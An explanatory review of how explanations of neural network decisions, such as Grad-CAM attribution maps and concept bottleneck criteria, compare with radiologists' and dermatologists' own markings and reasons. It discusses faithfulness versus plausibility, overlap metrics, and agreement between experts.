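# How far explanations of neural network decisions match human expert explanations

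## What is being compared, and what counts as a match

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Networks now read medical images, play board games and answer technical questions at or above expert level. An answer alone doesn't show why the network gave it, so researchers have developed many methods for extracting explanations from trained networks. One way to judge such an explanation is to compare it with a human expert's explanation of the same decision. This comparison is hard to interpret because neither explanation is a direct record of how the decision was made.

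Suppose a radiologist and a neural network read the same chest X-ray. The radiologist might report an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and no pneumonia. The network receives the X-ray as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, and processes it in a series of layers. Each layer has many small units, and each unit combines numbers from the previous layer into one new number, its activation. A layer's activations together are its representation of the X-ray. The last layer produces a score for each finding, and the network flags a finding if its score is above a set threshold. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the scores fit the labels on a large set of X-rays. The training set in *MedicalPatchNet* had 223,414 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, and each X-ray had yes-or-no labels for 14 classes. The labels don't include a location or a reason for any finding.

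### Explanations computed afterwards and explanations built in

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to the network after training. Occlusion, the easiest such method to picture, covers one small square of the film with grey, runs the network again and records how far the score for cardiomegaly drops, then does the same for every other square. Colouring each square by its drop gives an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which is a heat map of how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Other methods make the map from, for example, gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to small changes inside the network.

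Some networks have an explanation as part of their design. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, describe one whose output is a weighted sum:

ŷ = a + Σ πᵢ(x) · zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the value of pixel i, a is a constant, and πᵢ(x) is a weight that the network computes for each image x. The weights form the map, and the output is computed by applying them to the pixels, so the map is always consistent with the output. How the network arrived at the weights remains as opaque as before. The design also doesn't guarantee that the map will make sense to a reader. One version classified synthetic shapes accurately, but its weights picked out the shapes at close to chance level. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that must pass the same tests as any post-hoc method.

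### The forms an explanation can take

| Form | From the network | From the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | An attribution map over the film | A box or outline around the finding, or a record of gaze |
| Named criteria | Scores for signs such as "enlarged heart outline" | A list of the signs present |
| Rules | A condition that reproduces the output, such as "heart wider than half the chest" | The rule as textbooks teach it |
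| Written reasons | A generated sentence | The sentence in the report |

Collecting radiologists' annotations for the comparison takes work. For *VinDr-CXR*, a public collection of 18,000 films from two hospitals in Vietnam, 17 radiologists drew rectangles around abnormalities. Three of them labelled each training film independently, and the labels for each test film are the consensus of five. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2023), in *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, instead recorded radiologists' eye movements during dictation and matched stretches of gaze to the keywords they spoke. The two methods may yield different regions, because a box marks where a radiologist judges the finding to be, while gaze marks where the radiologist was looking around the time of naming it.

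### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. According to *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a plausible heat map for pneumonia on an X-ray should highlight the parts of the lungs where a radiologist would expect to see signs of it. Overlap with a radiologist's markings therefore measures plausibility, and a high score does not show whether the explanation is faithful.

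Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether a map correctly shows the network's process would already understand the network and not need the map. They also reject testing faithfulness by checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation. They imagine a text system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the highlighted words more than the highlighted punctuation, even though neither is related to how the system reached its answer.

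A faithfulness test has to alter the input. Erasing the parts that the explanation marks as important should change the output, while erasing the parts it marks as unimportant should not. Few methods pass completely, because any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that a method may be faithful enough for one task or kind of input but not for another.

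### Four combinations

An explanation can be faithful to the network or not, and it can agree with the expert or not. All four combinations occur with chest X-rays, or easily could.

An explanation can be faithful to the model and also agree with experts. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether heat maps overlapped with radiologists' outlines and, separately, whether the highlighted pixels affected the model's output. The maps of a standard X-ray classifier passed both tests. They matched the outlines better than shuffled maps did, and the classifier's score recovered faster when the experimenters restored a film's pixels in the order the map ranked them than when they used a random order. The margin on the second test was thin (0.690 against 0.666 on a scale where 1 is best), so the maps were only modestly faithful.

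An explanation can be faithful to the network and still disagree with the expert. *WeNLEX* (2026) presents a system that writes reasons for the outputs of a chest X-ray classifier. In one case, the reference labels listed lung opacity as evidence, but the classifier had not predicted it. A faithful reason has to leave out the opacity, so it doesn't match the reference. The same thing happens when a network relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of the film and a heatmap highlights the marker. The heatmap is still useful because it exposes a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but that an expert would reject.

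*Unfaithful, but agrees.* Here the network relies on the marker, but the heat map highlights the lungs. Lobet and Chiaromonte describe this situation for cancer scans, where clinicians may trust a prediction for the wrong reasons. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, points out that a heat map may overlap a lesion simply because of image structure or preprocessing. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in high-stakes decisions. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending.

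*Unfaithful, and disagrees.* Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. They made the maps from attention, the weights such a model gives to different parts of its input. For the base version of MedGemma, a medical model, the maps covered the radiologists' boxes slightly less than they covered randomly placed boxes. The maps also did not show which parts of the image the model relied on. Hiding a square with high attention tended, if anything, to affect the answer less than hiding one with low attention (a correlation of −0.098).

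### Three causes of a mismatch

A low overlap score between the network's map and the radiologist's box has several possible causes. The network may rely on different evidence from the radiologist, the explanation method may misrepresent a network that relies on much the same evidence, or another radiologist might have drawn the box elsewhere.

A network may base its decisions on different grounds than an expert would. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, cite earlier findings that X-ray networks often do worse at a new hospital, partly because they have learned cues specific to a site or to how it takes its images.

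The method can also be at fault, and one sign is that methods contradict each other. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) applied several attribution methods to the same text classifier and compared how each ranked the words by importance. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, two widely used methods, LIME and DeepLIFT, agreed at 0.07. Only pairs in which one method is a variant of the other reached roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Perhaps each method measures a slightly different kind of importance, but then a mismatch with an expert depends heavily on which method the researcher chose. Chapagai and colleagues found some of the same disagreement with X-ray networks. They scored how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and for one of their two networks, LIME's scores correlated only weakly with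 those of the other two methods.

The MedGemma results show that a comparison with an expert can be distorted when an explanation misreports what the model relied on. Covering squares of the image one at a time showed that about 15% of the influence on the base model's answer came from inside the radiologist's box. The attention map put about 9% there. The model therefore relied on the radiologist's region more than the attention map suggested, though still not much.

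On the expert's side, radiologists can disagree with each other, and a single radiologist can be mistaken about what led to the decision.

### How well experts can explain themselves

The classic evidence that people misjudge their own reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody offered position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain such a choice by settling on a plausible cause, such as the knit or the sheerness, rather than by remembering how they made it.

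The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the study concerns the causes of a decision process, when the proper target of introspection is the process itself. Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments is harder to dismiss. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five facts, judged the applicant, and then reported how each fact had swayed them. The correlation between the reported and true effects was 0.94 for judgements of intelligence and −0.31 for liking. People who guessed at the effects without seeing the file were about as accurate on every judgement, as one would expect if both groups were drawing on common assumptions.

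Professionals have more of these assumptions because their training supplies them. Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers that compared the weight each person claimed to give a factor with the weight their judgements implied. The studies found serious discrepancies but also some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the correspondence to formal rules, since a clinician can recite which test scale ought to matter without observing their own thinking. A radiologist's stated reason could likewise come from a textbook.

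Newer work gives self-report more support. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then stated how much each attribute had counted. Stated and actual weights correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. The choosers were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, which the shared-assumptions account does not predict. These results seriously weaken any blanket claim that people cannot report their reasons. They may not carry over to reading an X-ray, because the participants were given a list of named attributes, which a radiologist recognising a faint shadow does not have.

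*Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom* (Hegdé and Bart, 2018) describes an experiment that is closer to the radiologist's position. Participants learned to tell apart two categories, P and Q, of computer-generated "digital embryos", which are unfamiliar three-dimensional shapes, from labelled examples alone. Training continued until they performed at a level equivalent to about 80% hits and 20% false alarms for three consecutive blocks of 40 trials, which took 19 blocks on average. The newly trained experts then sorted more embryos and wrote a reason for each decision. They were asked to write so that someone who had never seen the categories could do the task from the reason alone. They also rated each reason from 0 to 100 for how fully it accounted for the decision.

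Novices then tried to sort the same embryos and, with no help, performed at chance. The experts' written reasons raised the novices' performance modestly above chance. The experts' decisions alone helped more, and adding the reasons brought no further gain. When the experimenters said the material came from untrained people, the novices fell back to chance, so part of the benefit came from deference to the experts.

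In Hegdé and Bart's study, experts could not tell which of their explanations would help novices. One expert sorted an embryo correctly, wrote "P has light and straight nerve tail" and rated this explanation 93, but novices who read it got 0% right. An expert gave their own explanation "Triangle at the end of the neck vein is shadowy for Q" only 52, but novices who read it got 78% right. Explanations that pointed to a particular spot generally worked better than remarks about overall shape. No two experts wrote the same explanation, although identical wording is a strict standard for a match. The study had only 13 participants, with just four novices in the main comparison, and the shapes have no established vocabulary. Radiologists do have one, so they may well explain their decisions better.

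### Agreement between experts as the benchmark

An expert's explanation can be imperfect, and another expert might give a somewhat different one, so a network's explanation should be judged by whether it comes as close to the reference as a second expert's does. A network that matched one radiologist's boxes perfectly would also reproduce that radiologist's habits and mistakes. The comparison requires scoring the second expert in the same way as the network, on the same films. In Chapagai and colleagues' X-ray test, for example, the radiologists' points landed inside the reference outline for 88.8% of findings, and the better network's map peaks did so for 57.5%. The gap to explain is therefore about 31 percentage points, rather than the 42 between the network and a perfect score.

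The comparison also needs a chance baseline, because some overlap happens by luck. Luck is more likely to produce overlap with a large heart than with a small nodule, so Sadanandan and Behzadan also scored their maps against randomly placed boxes. When experts agree with each other barely more than chance, the baseline is close to the expert benchmark, and a network's score between the two means very little. Two radiologists who learned from the same textbook may also agree on a reason that neither of them actually used. Agreement between experts therefore sets the standard only for plausibility, and a network that reaches it still has to pass a separate test of faithfulness.

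## Highlighted image regions against experts' markings

Radiologists have outlined findings on several public collections of chest X-rays, and for one collection a second group of radiologists outlined them again. Researchers can therefore score both a network's attribution maps and the second group's outlines against the first group's. Most of the maps they have tested come from a method called Grad-CAM.

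### How Grad-CAM makes a region

Grad-CAM is popular because it is simple and works on a trained network without altering it, as *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* notes. It uses the network's last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small pattern detectors over its input, and each detector produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high numbers wherever its pattern occurs. To explain a score for cardiomegaly, Grad-CAM takes four steps:

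1. Run the network on the film and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, A₁ to A_K.
2. Compute the gradient of the cardiomegaly score for every activation, and average the gradients over each feature map. The average is that feature map's weight, wₖ.
3. At each position in the grid, multiply the activations by their weights and add them up. Replace negative totals with zero: M = max(0, Σ wₖAₖ).
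4. Stretch the grid M to the size of the film.

The grid is coarse. It typically has 14 × 14 cells, and a hospital film is often about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square roughly 140 pixels on a side.

For some networks the map is closer to the decision than these steps suggest. Many classifiers compute the score by averaging each feature map over the grid and then adding up the averages with fixed weights. Taking the weighted total in each cell first, then averaging over all cells, gives the same score. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that for such networks the map is an exact rearrangement of the score and not independent evidence about it. The evidence still may not lie directly beneath a bright cell, because by the last layer each cell has received information from a wide area of the film.

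To compare the map with an expert's outline, researchers turn the map into a region. They rescale its values to run from 0 to 1, pick a cut-off, and count every pixel above it as highlighted. They often pick the cut-off with Otsu's method, which chooses the value that best separates bright pixels from dark ones.

Intersection over union is the number of pixels in both the expert's region and the highlighted region, divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose an expert marks 400 pixels, the map highlights 900, and 300 pixels are in both. The union is 400 + 900 − 300 = 1,000 pixels, so the score is 300/1,000 = 0.30. The map covers three quarters of the expert's region, but the score is low mainly because 600 highlighted pixels lie outside it. A 900-pixel map that contained the expert's whole region would still score only 400/900, or 0.44.

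Hit rate is a less strict measure because it uses only the brightest pixel of each map. A case counts as a hit if that pixel lies inside the expert's region, and the hit rate is the share of cases that are hits.

### Seven methods against radiologists

CheXlocalize, released in 2022, contains markings from two groups of radiologists. Its test set has 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients at Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined ten kinds of finding, and their outlines are the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each. Both groups knew which findings were present and only had to locate them.

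The CheXlocalize team trained convolutional networks of three designs, all several years old by then, on whole-film labels. They averaged the maps of 30 trained networks at a time and tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. All seven did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. The best combination was generally Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121. In relative terms, its average intersection over union was 24.0% below the radiologists' and its average hit rate was 29.4% below. The radiologists' average hit rate was 0.814, so this combination's was about 0.57.

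The gap varied widely between findings. It was widest for lung lesions, which are often small, at 76.2% on overlap and 65.9% on hit rate. The network recognised support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, very well. Given one film with a device and one without, it scored the film with the device higher 96.9% of the time. Yet the overlap for devices was only 0.163, and the brightest point landed on a device in 35.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the radiologists.

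The maps overlapped with the reference better than the radiologists' own markings did on two findings, atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and consolidation (in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces). The margin for consolidation was 128%, probably in large part because the radiologists set a low benchmark. Their hit rate, which measures how often their points fell inside the reference outline, was only 51% for consolidation. It was 87% for atelectasis, so a low benchmark explains that result less well. The maps did not significantly beat the radiologists' hit rate on any finding.

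Size and shape explained part of the pattern. Predicted overlap rose by about 0.57 from the smallest to the largest examples of a finding. It fell by about 0.42 from the least to the most elongated examples, and by about 0.26 as shapes became more irregular. The number of separate patches on a film had no clear effect. The team suspected that the coarse grid lowered the overlap, because it cannot trace a thin tube or a small nodule, but they could not rule out that the networks relied on the wrong parts of the image.

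Other specialties have similar mismatches. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) trained 20 networks to diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the back of the eye and applied nine saliency map methods. Doctors look for enlargement of the cup, a hollow in the optic disc where the nerve leaves the eye. The researchers added up the maps over many images and ranked sectors by how often they mattered. The ranking generally disagreed with medical criteria, and one of the most influential areas was the background outside the disc.

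### Newer systems on the same films

All of these networks are old by current standards, but later systems tested on the CheXlocalize films have not closed the gap. *MedicalPatchNet* is the most informative of them because its map is part of the computation. It cuts a film of 512 × 512 pixels into 64 squares, runs the same network on each square separately, and averages the 64 results for each finding. Each result can be positive, negative or close to zero. The squares exchange no information before the averaging, so the map of results shows exactly how much each square contributed. This restriction barely reduced accuracy, with the system scoring 0.907 for ranking films on the ten findings, against 0.908 for a standard network of the same type (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

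The brightest point of the vote map fell inside the radiologists' outline in 48.5% of cases on average, against 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the standard network. But the unweighted map beat Grad-CAM on only four of the ten findings, and two of those, lung lesion and pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), have very wide margins of error. A variant that weights the votes by the network's confidence averaged slightly less, 47.1%, but beat Grad-CAM on nine findings. When the evaluation left out wrong diagnoses, Grad-CAM++ still scored best on overlap.

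MedicalPatchNet also helps with the question that the CheXlocalize team had to leave open. Its votes show exactly how much each square contributed, yet their peak fell outside the radiologists' outline about half the time. Some misses may come from the size of the squares, since a vote doesn't show where within its square the evidence lies. But a faulty explanation method can't be the whole reason for this network's gap with radiologists, because on many films its strongest evidence lies outside the region a radiologist would outline.

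Vision-language models can be asked directly where a finding is. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) laid an 8 × 8 grid over each film, told the model which finding was present and asked for the cell where it was most prominent. GPT-5 was right 49.7% of the time, GPT-4 39.1% and MedGemma 17.7%, while random choice would score 11.9%. Newer models have since replaced all three. These answers also differ from attribution maps as evidence, because a model that can locate a finding on request may not have used that location in a diagnosis.

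| What produced the point | Average hit rate | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| CheXlocalize team: Grad-CAM, DenseNet-121 | about 0.57 | 0.814 |
| Gosai and colleagues: GPT-5, asked to point | 0.497 | 0.801 |
| *MedicalPatchNet*: patch votes | 0.485 | 0.814 |
| *MedicalPatchNet*: Grad-CAM, standard network | 0.376 | 0.814 |
| Chapagai and colleagues: Grad-CAM, DenseNet-121 | 0.575 | 0.888 |
| Chapagai and colleagues: Grad-CAM, vision transformer | 0.381 | 0.888 |

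The radiologists' figure varies because the studies cover different findings. Gosai and colleagues left out support devices, and Chapagai and colleagues left out findings including lung opacity, for which the radiologists' hit rate was only 0.559. The last row is for a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts an image into patches and passes information between them. Grad-CAM is poorly suited to this design, and its maps barely agreed with those of two other methods, so 0.381 may understate how much the network relied on the right regions.

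The 2022 Grad-CAM result is still about as good as any in the table, but progress hasn't necessarily stopped, since *MedicalPatchNet* and Chapagai and colleagues trained single networks to study explanations, not to set a localisation record. On a different set of films, *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a system developed in Thailand whose heat maps located 77.9% of the lesions that radiologists had marked, counting a match when the intersection over union was at least 0.5. Of the six findings, the system did worst on pneumothorax (63.6%), which is thin and lies at the edge of the lung. The overall result is strong for a network trained without any marked regions, and it suggests that the older scores can be exceeded.

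### Why overlap can mislead

A higher overlap score does not always mean a better explanation. For cardiomegaly, a radiologist naturally outlines the whole heart, but a network may need only the edges, which show how wide the heart is. *MedicalPatchNet* gives this as an example of two reasonable markings that differ. If the heart filled 400 pixels and the map highlighted a strip of 100 pixels just inside its border, the intersection over union would be 0.25, even though the radiologist and the network were both judging the heart's size. If the map's brightest pixel fell just outside the border, it would count as a miss.

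A high score can be just as misleading, because a model can score well on any finding that rarely moves just by choosing its usual location. In Gosai and colleagues' test, GPT-4 located cardiomegaly correctly in 89.1% of films, compared with 72.0% for GPT-5, by consistently choosing cells near the centre, where the heart usually is. It also chose central cells, often over the heart, for fluid in the lungs, and it located that finding poorly.

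The reference markings also have weaknesses. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) notes that a single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes in ChestX-ray14, another widely used collection, after seeing the label. People may also mark the wrong things. *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which participants ranked the parts of a scene by their importance for recognising it. They put the main object first and neglected its surroundings. Other participants then needed fewer parts to recognise the scenes when a network's map, rather than the first group's ranking, set the order. The paper also describes an experiment in which maps of people's eye movements matched what a network relied on better than four attribution methods did. If that holds more widely, some networks are closer to human viewers than their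 attribution maps suggest.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that needs no expert, which involves replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and computing the map again. The random network has learned nothing about the task, so a map that hardly changes must come from the image itself, for example from its strong edges. Some popular methods fail this check. Their maps could still overlap closely with an expert's outline, because organs and lesions have edges too.

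Chapagai and colleagues ran the test on both of their networks. Randomising only the final classification step made the new Grad-CAM maps almost unrelated to the originals, with an average correlation of 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for the transformer. Both networks passed, so their maps depend on what they learned. The test is not very demanding, however, since the transformer's maps passed even though they disagreed with the other two methods.

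Doctors would mostly want a map to warn them that a particular diagnosis is wrong, and Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether maps can do this. About half to two thirds of their networks' positive findings were false alarms. They used their chest-concentration scores as a rough measure of a map's plausibility. At the hospital that supplied the training films, these scores separated DenseNet-121's correct findings from its false alarms no better than chance. They did somewhat better on films from Vietnam, where keeping only the half of the findings with the most concentrated maps lowered the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 50.3%. Keeping the half in which the network was most confident lowered it to 42.1%. Adding the map scores to confidence never helped by a meaningful amount.

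Overlap is more useful for finding out what a network relies on across many images. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan trained two networks to read handwritten digits from images with a coloured square in one corner. The colour indicated the digit for the first network and was random for the second. Both scored above 98% on test images in which the colours matched the digits. The brightest point of the map fell on the digit in 4.8% of images for the first network and 69.9% for the second. The low score exposed the first network's problem without anyone having to suspect the square beforehand. X-ray networks have similar shortcuts. In one false diagnosis of pneumothorax, MedicalPatchNet's votes and three other map methods all highlighted a chest tube.

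### Testing whether a map helps people predict the network

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object to using human markings as the standard. Scoring a map against them assumes that the network uses the same features as people, which research on shortcuts has shown is often false. They propose testing whether a map helps someone understand the network well enough to predict its answers on new images, including when it will be wrong.

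The experiment had 1,150 online participants. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five images with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some participants also saw an attribution map with each of the five study images. Nobody saw a map during the test, so a map could not help by giving away the answer for the image being tested, a problem that Jacovi and Goldberg illustrated with random highlights. A method's usefulness is the accuracy of people who studied its maps divided by that of people who studied without maps.

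The results depended heavily on the task. One network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After three sessions, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted its answers 84.1% of the time, against 62.9% for people without maps. On a second task, with two families of leaves that look alike to non-specialists, the gains were smaller and different methods worked best. None of the six methods helped on the third task, which used kit foxes and red foxes that a network often confused. On two of the three tasks, participants who saw maps unrelated to the network did slightly worse than those who saw no maps.

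Faithfulness scores did not predict which maps would be useful, and some of the least useful methods had the highest scores. Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox maps failed because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. A map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the network is responding to their shape, size or colour. Across the tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three tasks.

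Experts can also disagree about what a highlighted area shows. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, asked 36 radiologists to describe the areas of lung CT scans that had most affected a network's judgement of cancer. By a strict count, they agreed on the basic label, such as "vessel" or "nodule", for only 5 of 41 areas, though average agreement was around 70% on the scans that the network had classified correctly. Still, two radiologists can accept the same highlighted area but think the network relied on it for different reasons.

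Predicting the network's decisions tests understanding better than overlap does. But it doesn't measure agreement with experts, and a map could pass the test by revealing a strategy that every expert would reject, as the husky maps did.

### Whether more accurate networks rely on the regions people use

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) found that, for photographs of everyday objects and animals, the mismatch between the regions highlighted for networks and those chosen by people grew as networks improved. The human maps came from a game in which players revealed the parts of an image that would best help a partner recognise it. The players had no special expertise, although most adults are very good at recognising such objects and animals.

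Fel and colleagues made gradient maps for 84 networks and correlated them with the human maps. They divided the results by 0.66, the correlation between two halves of the human group, so that 100% would mean matching people as well as people match each other. The closest match to people was 38%, and the most accurate network, ConvNeXt, reached only 22%. More accurate networks matched people better up to a point, then worse beyond it. An average human map, which mostly highlights the centre, did at least as well as half of the networks when applied to every image.

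Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, repeated the comparison with hundreds of networks, including some at least as accurate as humans on these photographs. The match was closest for a network trained to resist small distortions designed to fool it, and was steeply lower for more accurate networks. They report that the most accurate networks rely more on backgrounds, overall image statistics and even watermarks.

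Some of this decline may come from the maps. Both studies used gradients, and Bang and colleagues, who examined 195 networks, found that gradient maps of transformers often consist of rectangular blocks, so they warn against comparing the scores of transformers and convolutional networks. Many recent high-accuracy networks are transformers, so the downward trend could be partly an artefact. The maps probably don't explain all of it, because ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, also scored low. Accuracy is also a poor guide to the regions a network uses, since Bang and colleagues found accurate networks that matched human-drawn boxes poorly and inaccurate ones that matched them well.

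It is also unclear whether the trend extends to expert tasks. Linsley and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar strategies may be an advantage in medical imaging, where a network might use real signs of disease that doctors overlook. If so, a poor match with a radiologist's outline could mean either that the network has found such a sign or that it is using a shortcut, and the overlap score alone is not enough to tell which.

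Networks can match human maps more closely without losing accuracy. Fel and colleagues retrained several networks with a penalty for differences between the network's map and the human one. A vision transformer went from 28.7% to 72.6% on their measure, and its accuracy rose by 4%. The first gain is unsurprising because the training targeted it directly. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the network itself had changed. People and networks judged whether a picture contained an animal when they could see only some of its important pixels. As more pixels appeared, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose in a more human-like way than the original's, although its training had not targeted this.

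## Networks trained to name the criteria experts use

A dermatologist's explanation names features, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole, whereas a heat map does not. A network can explain its output this way if its designers make the named criteria a step in the computation. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) turned this older idea into a general method for modern networks.

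### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck network has two parts. The first, g, takes an image x and outputs a score for each criterion on a fixed list, ĉ = g(x). The second, f, computes the decision ŷ = f(ĉ) from those scores. The scores are called a bottleneck because the image can affect the decision only through them. Training requires images labeled with both the criteria and the decision.

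Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays for which radiologists had graded the severity of arthritis and ten signs of it, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The network's typical error was 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, slightly lower than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as the criteria, it named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Making the decision depend on criteria therefore reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) applied the design to chest X-rays, using 13 findings from radiologists' reports, including an enlarged heart, to predict whether an X-ray was normal.

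An expert who disagrees with a criterion's score can overwrite it, and f then recomputes the decision. If the network gives a high score for a bone spur but the radiologist recognises an artefact, she can set the score to zero and see whether the severity grade falls. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the network's scores with the recorded labels. Correcting two criteria per X-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, so the experiment shows how the network responds to correct criteria, which doctors may not always supply.

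Correcting a score helps only if the score measures the criterion it is named after. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training g, which scores the criteria, and f, which makes the decision from those scores. In independent training, f learns from the experts' labels for the criteria. In sequential training, f learns from the scores of an already trained g. In joint training, both learn together, and a weight λ sets how much errors in the criteria count relative to errors in the decision. With λ at 0.01 on the knee X-rays, the scores departed from what the radiologists meant by the criteria, and replacing them with the correct values made the severity grades slightly worse. Independent training gave the best results when all ten scores were correct.

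### Melanoma criteria from a network and from clinicians

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) directly compares a network's criteria with those of clinicians. The network distinguishes melanoma from benign moles (nevi) in magnified photographs of the skin.

Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions. They knew each lesion's biopsy diagnosis and explained it by picking criteria from a fixed list and outlining where each one appeared. One annotated every image, and the other 13 each covered 200 to 300 lesions, so every lesion had at least two annotators. The training labels for each lesion included every criterion that any annotator had picked for it.

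The list has ten criteria for melanoma, including grey patterns, thick branched lines and black dots at the edge, and eight for nevus, including a single pattern in a single colour. The network scores the criteria, and a fixed rule diagnoses melanoma if at least two melanoma criteria are present and nevus otherwise. Chanda and colleagues chose a threshold of two because it best balanced missed melanomas against false alarms. A checklist that dermatologists already use has a similar threshold. Training also penalised the network when the Grad-CAM map for a criterion differed from the dermatologists' outlines.

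The network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on nevi) was 81%. A network of the same type trained without the annotations reached 80%. With 200 test lesions, both figures have a margin of error of more than five points, so training with the annotations did not measurably change accuracy.

The 116 clinicians who completed the test were almost all dermatologists, about 30% of them still in training. They diagnosed sets of 15 images in three phases, at least two weeks apart:

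1. They worked without help, picked criteria from the same list and outlined them on the image.
2. They saw the network's diagnosis.
3. They saw the network's diagnosis and its criteria, with the region for each criterion outlined.

Seven of the clinicians joined only for the second and third phases.

To compare two lists of criteria, Chanda and colleagues used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the total length of both lists:

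Dice = 2 × shared / (length of list A + length of list B)

Suppose a clinician picks grey patterns, white lines and black dots at the edge, while the network picks grey patterns and thick branched lines. They share one criterion, so the score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The same formula can compare regions by counting pixels instead of criteria.

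| What the comparison covers | Mean Dice coefficient |
|---|---|
| Criteria: network and clinician | 0.27 |
| Criteria: two clinicians | 0.28 |
| Criteria: network and clinician, both diagnosing melanoma | 0.46 |
| Criteria: network and clinician, both diagnosing nevus | 0.23 |
| Regions: this network and clinician | 0.48 |
| Regions: ordinary network and clinician | 0.39 |

### What "strong alignment" means when experts disagree

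The network's criteria matched a clinician's about as well as another clinician's did, so Chanda and colleagues' description of these results as strong alignment is fair by that standard. But two clinicians' criteria overlapped very little. A score of 0.28 is roughly what lists of three and four criteria get when they share one. The median was close to zero both for the network and for pairs of clinicians, so in about half of the comparisons the two lists probably shared nothing.

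Part of the disagreement is about the diagnosis. The melanoma and nevus lists have no criteria in common, so people who reach different diagnoses will usually share few reasons or none. Different diagnoses must have been common, because the clinicians' balanced accuracy without help was only 66.2%. Vocabulary may also contribute, because dermatologists have no single agreed system for describing these lesions. Two of them could see the same feature but choose different entries from an unfamiliar list.

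Some overlap between the network's criteria and the clinicians' would occur by chance. Seven of the ten melanoma criteria can apply anywhere on the body, and two people who each picked two of those seven at random would score about 0.29 on average. The network's 0.46 on melanomas is well above that, and it is the best evidence in the study that the network picks criteria as clinicians do. For nevi, two people who each picked one of the six generally applicable criteria at random would average 0.17, not far below the network's 0.23. Chance agreement is probably higher than these rough estimates in both cases, because clinicians use some criteria much more often than others.

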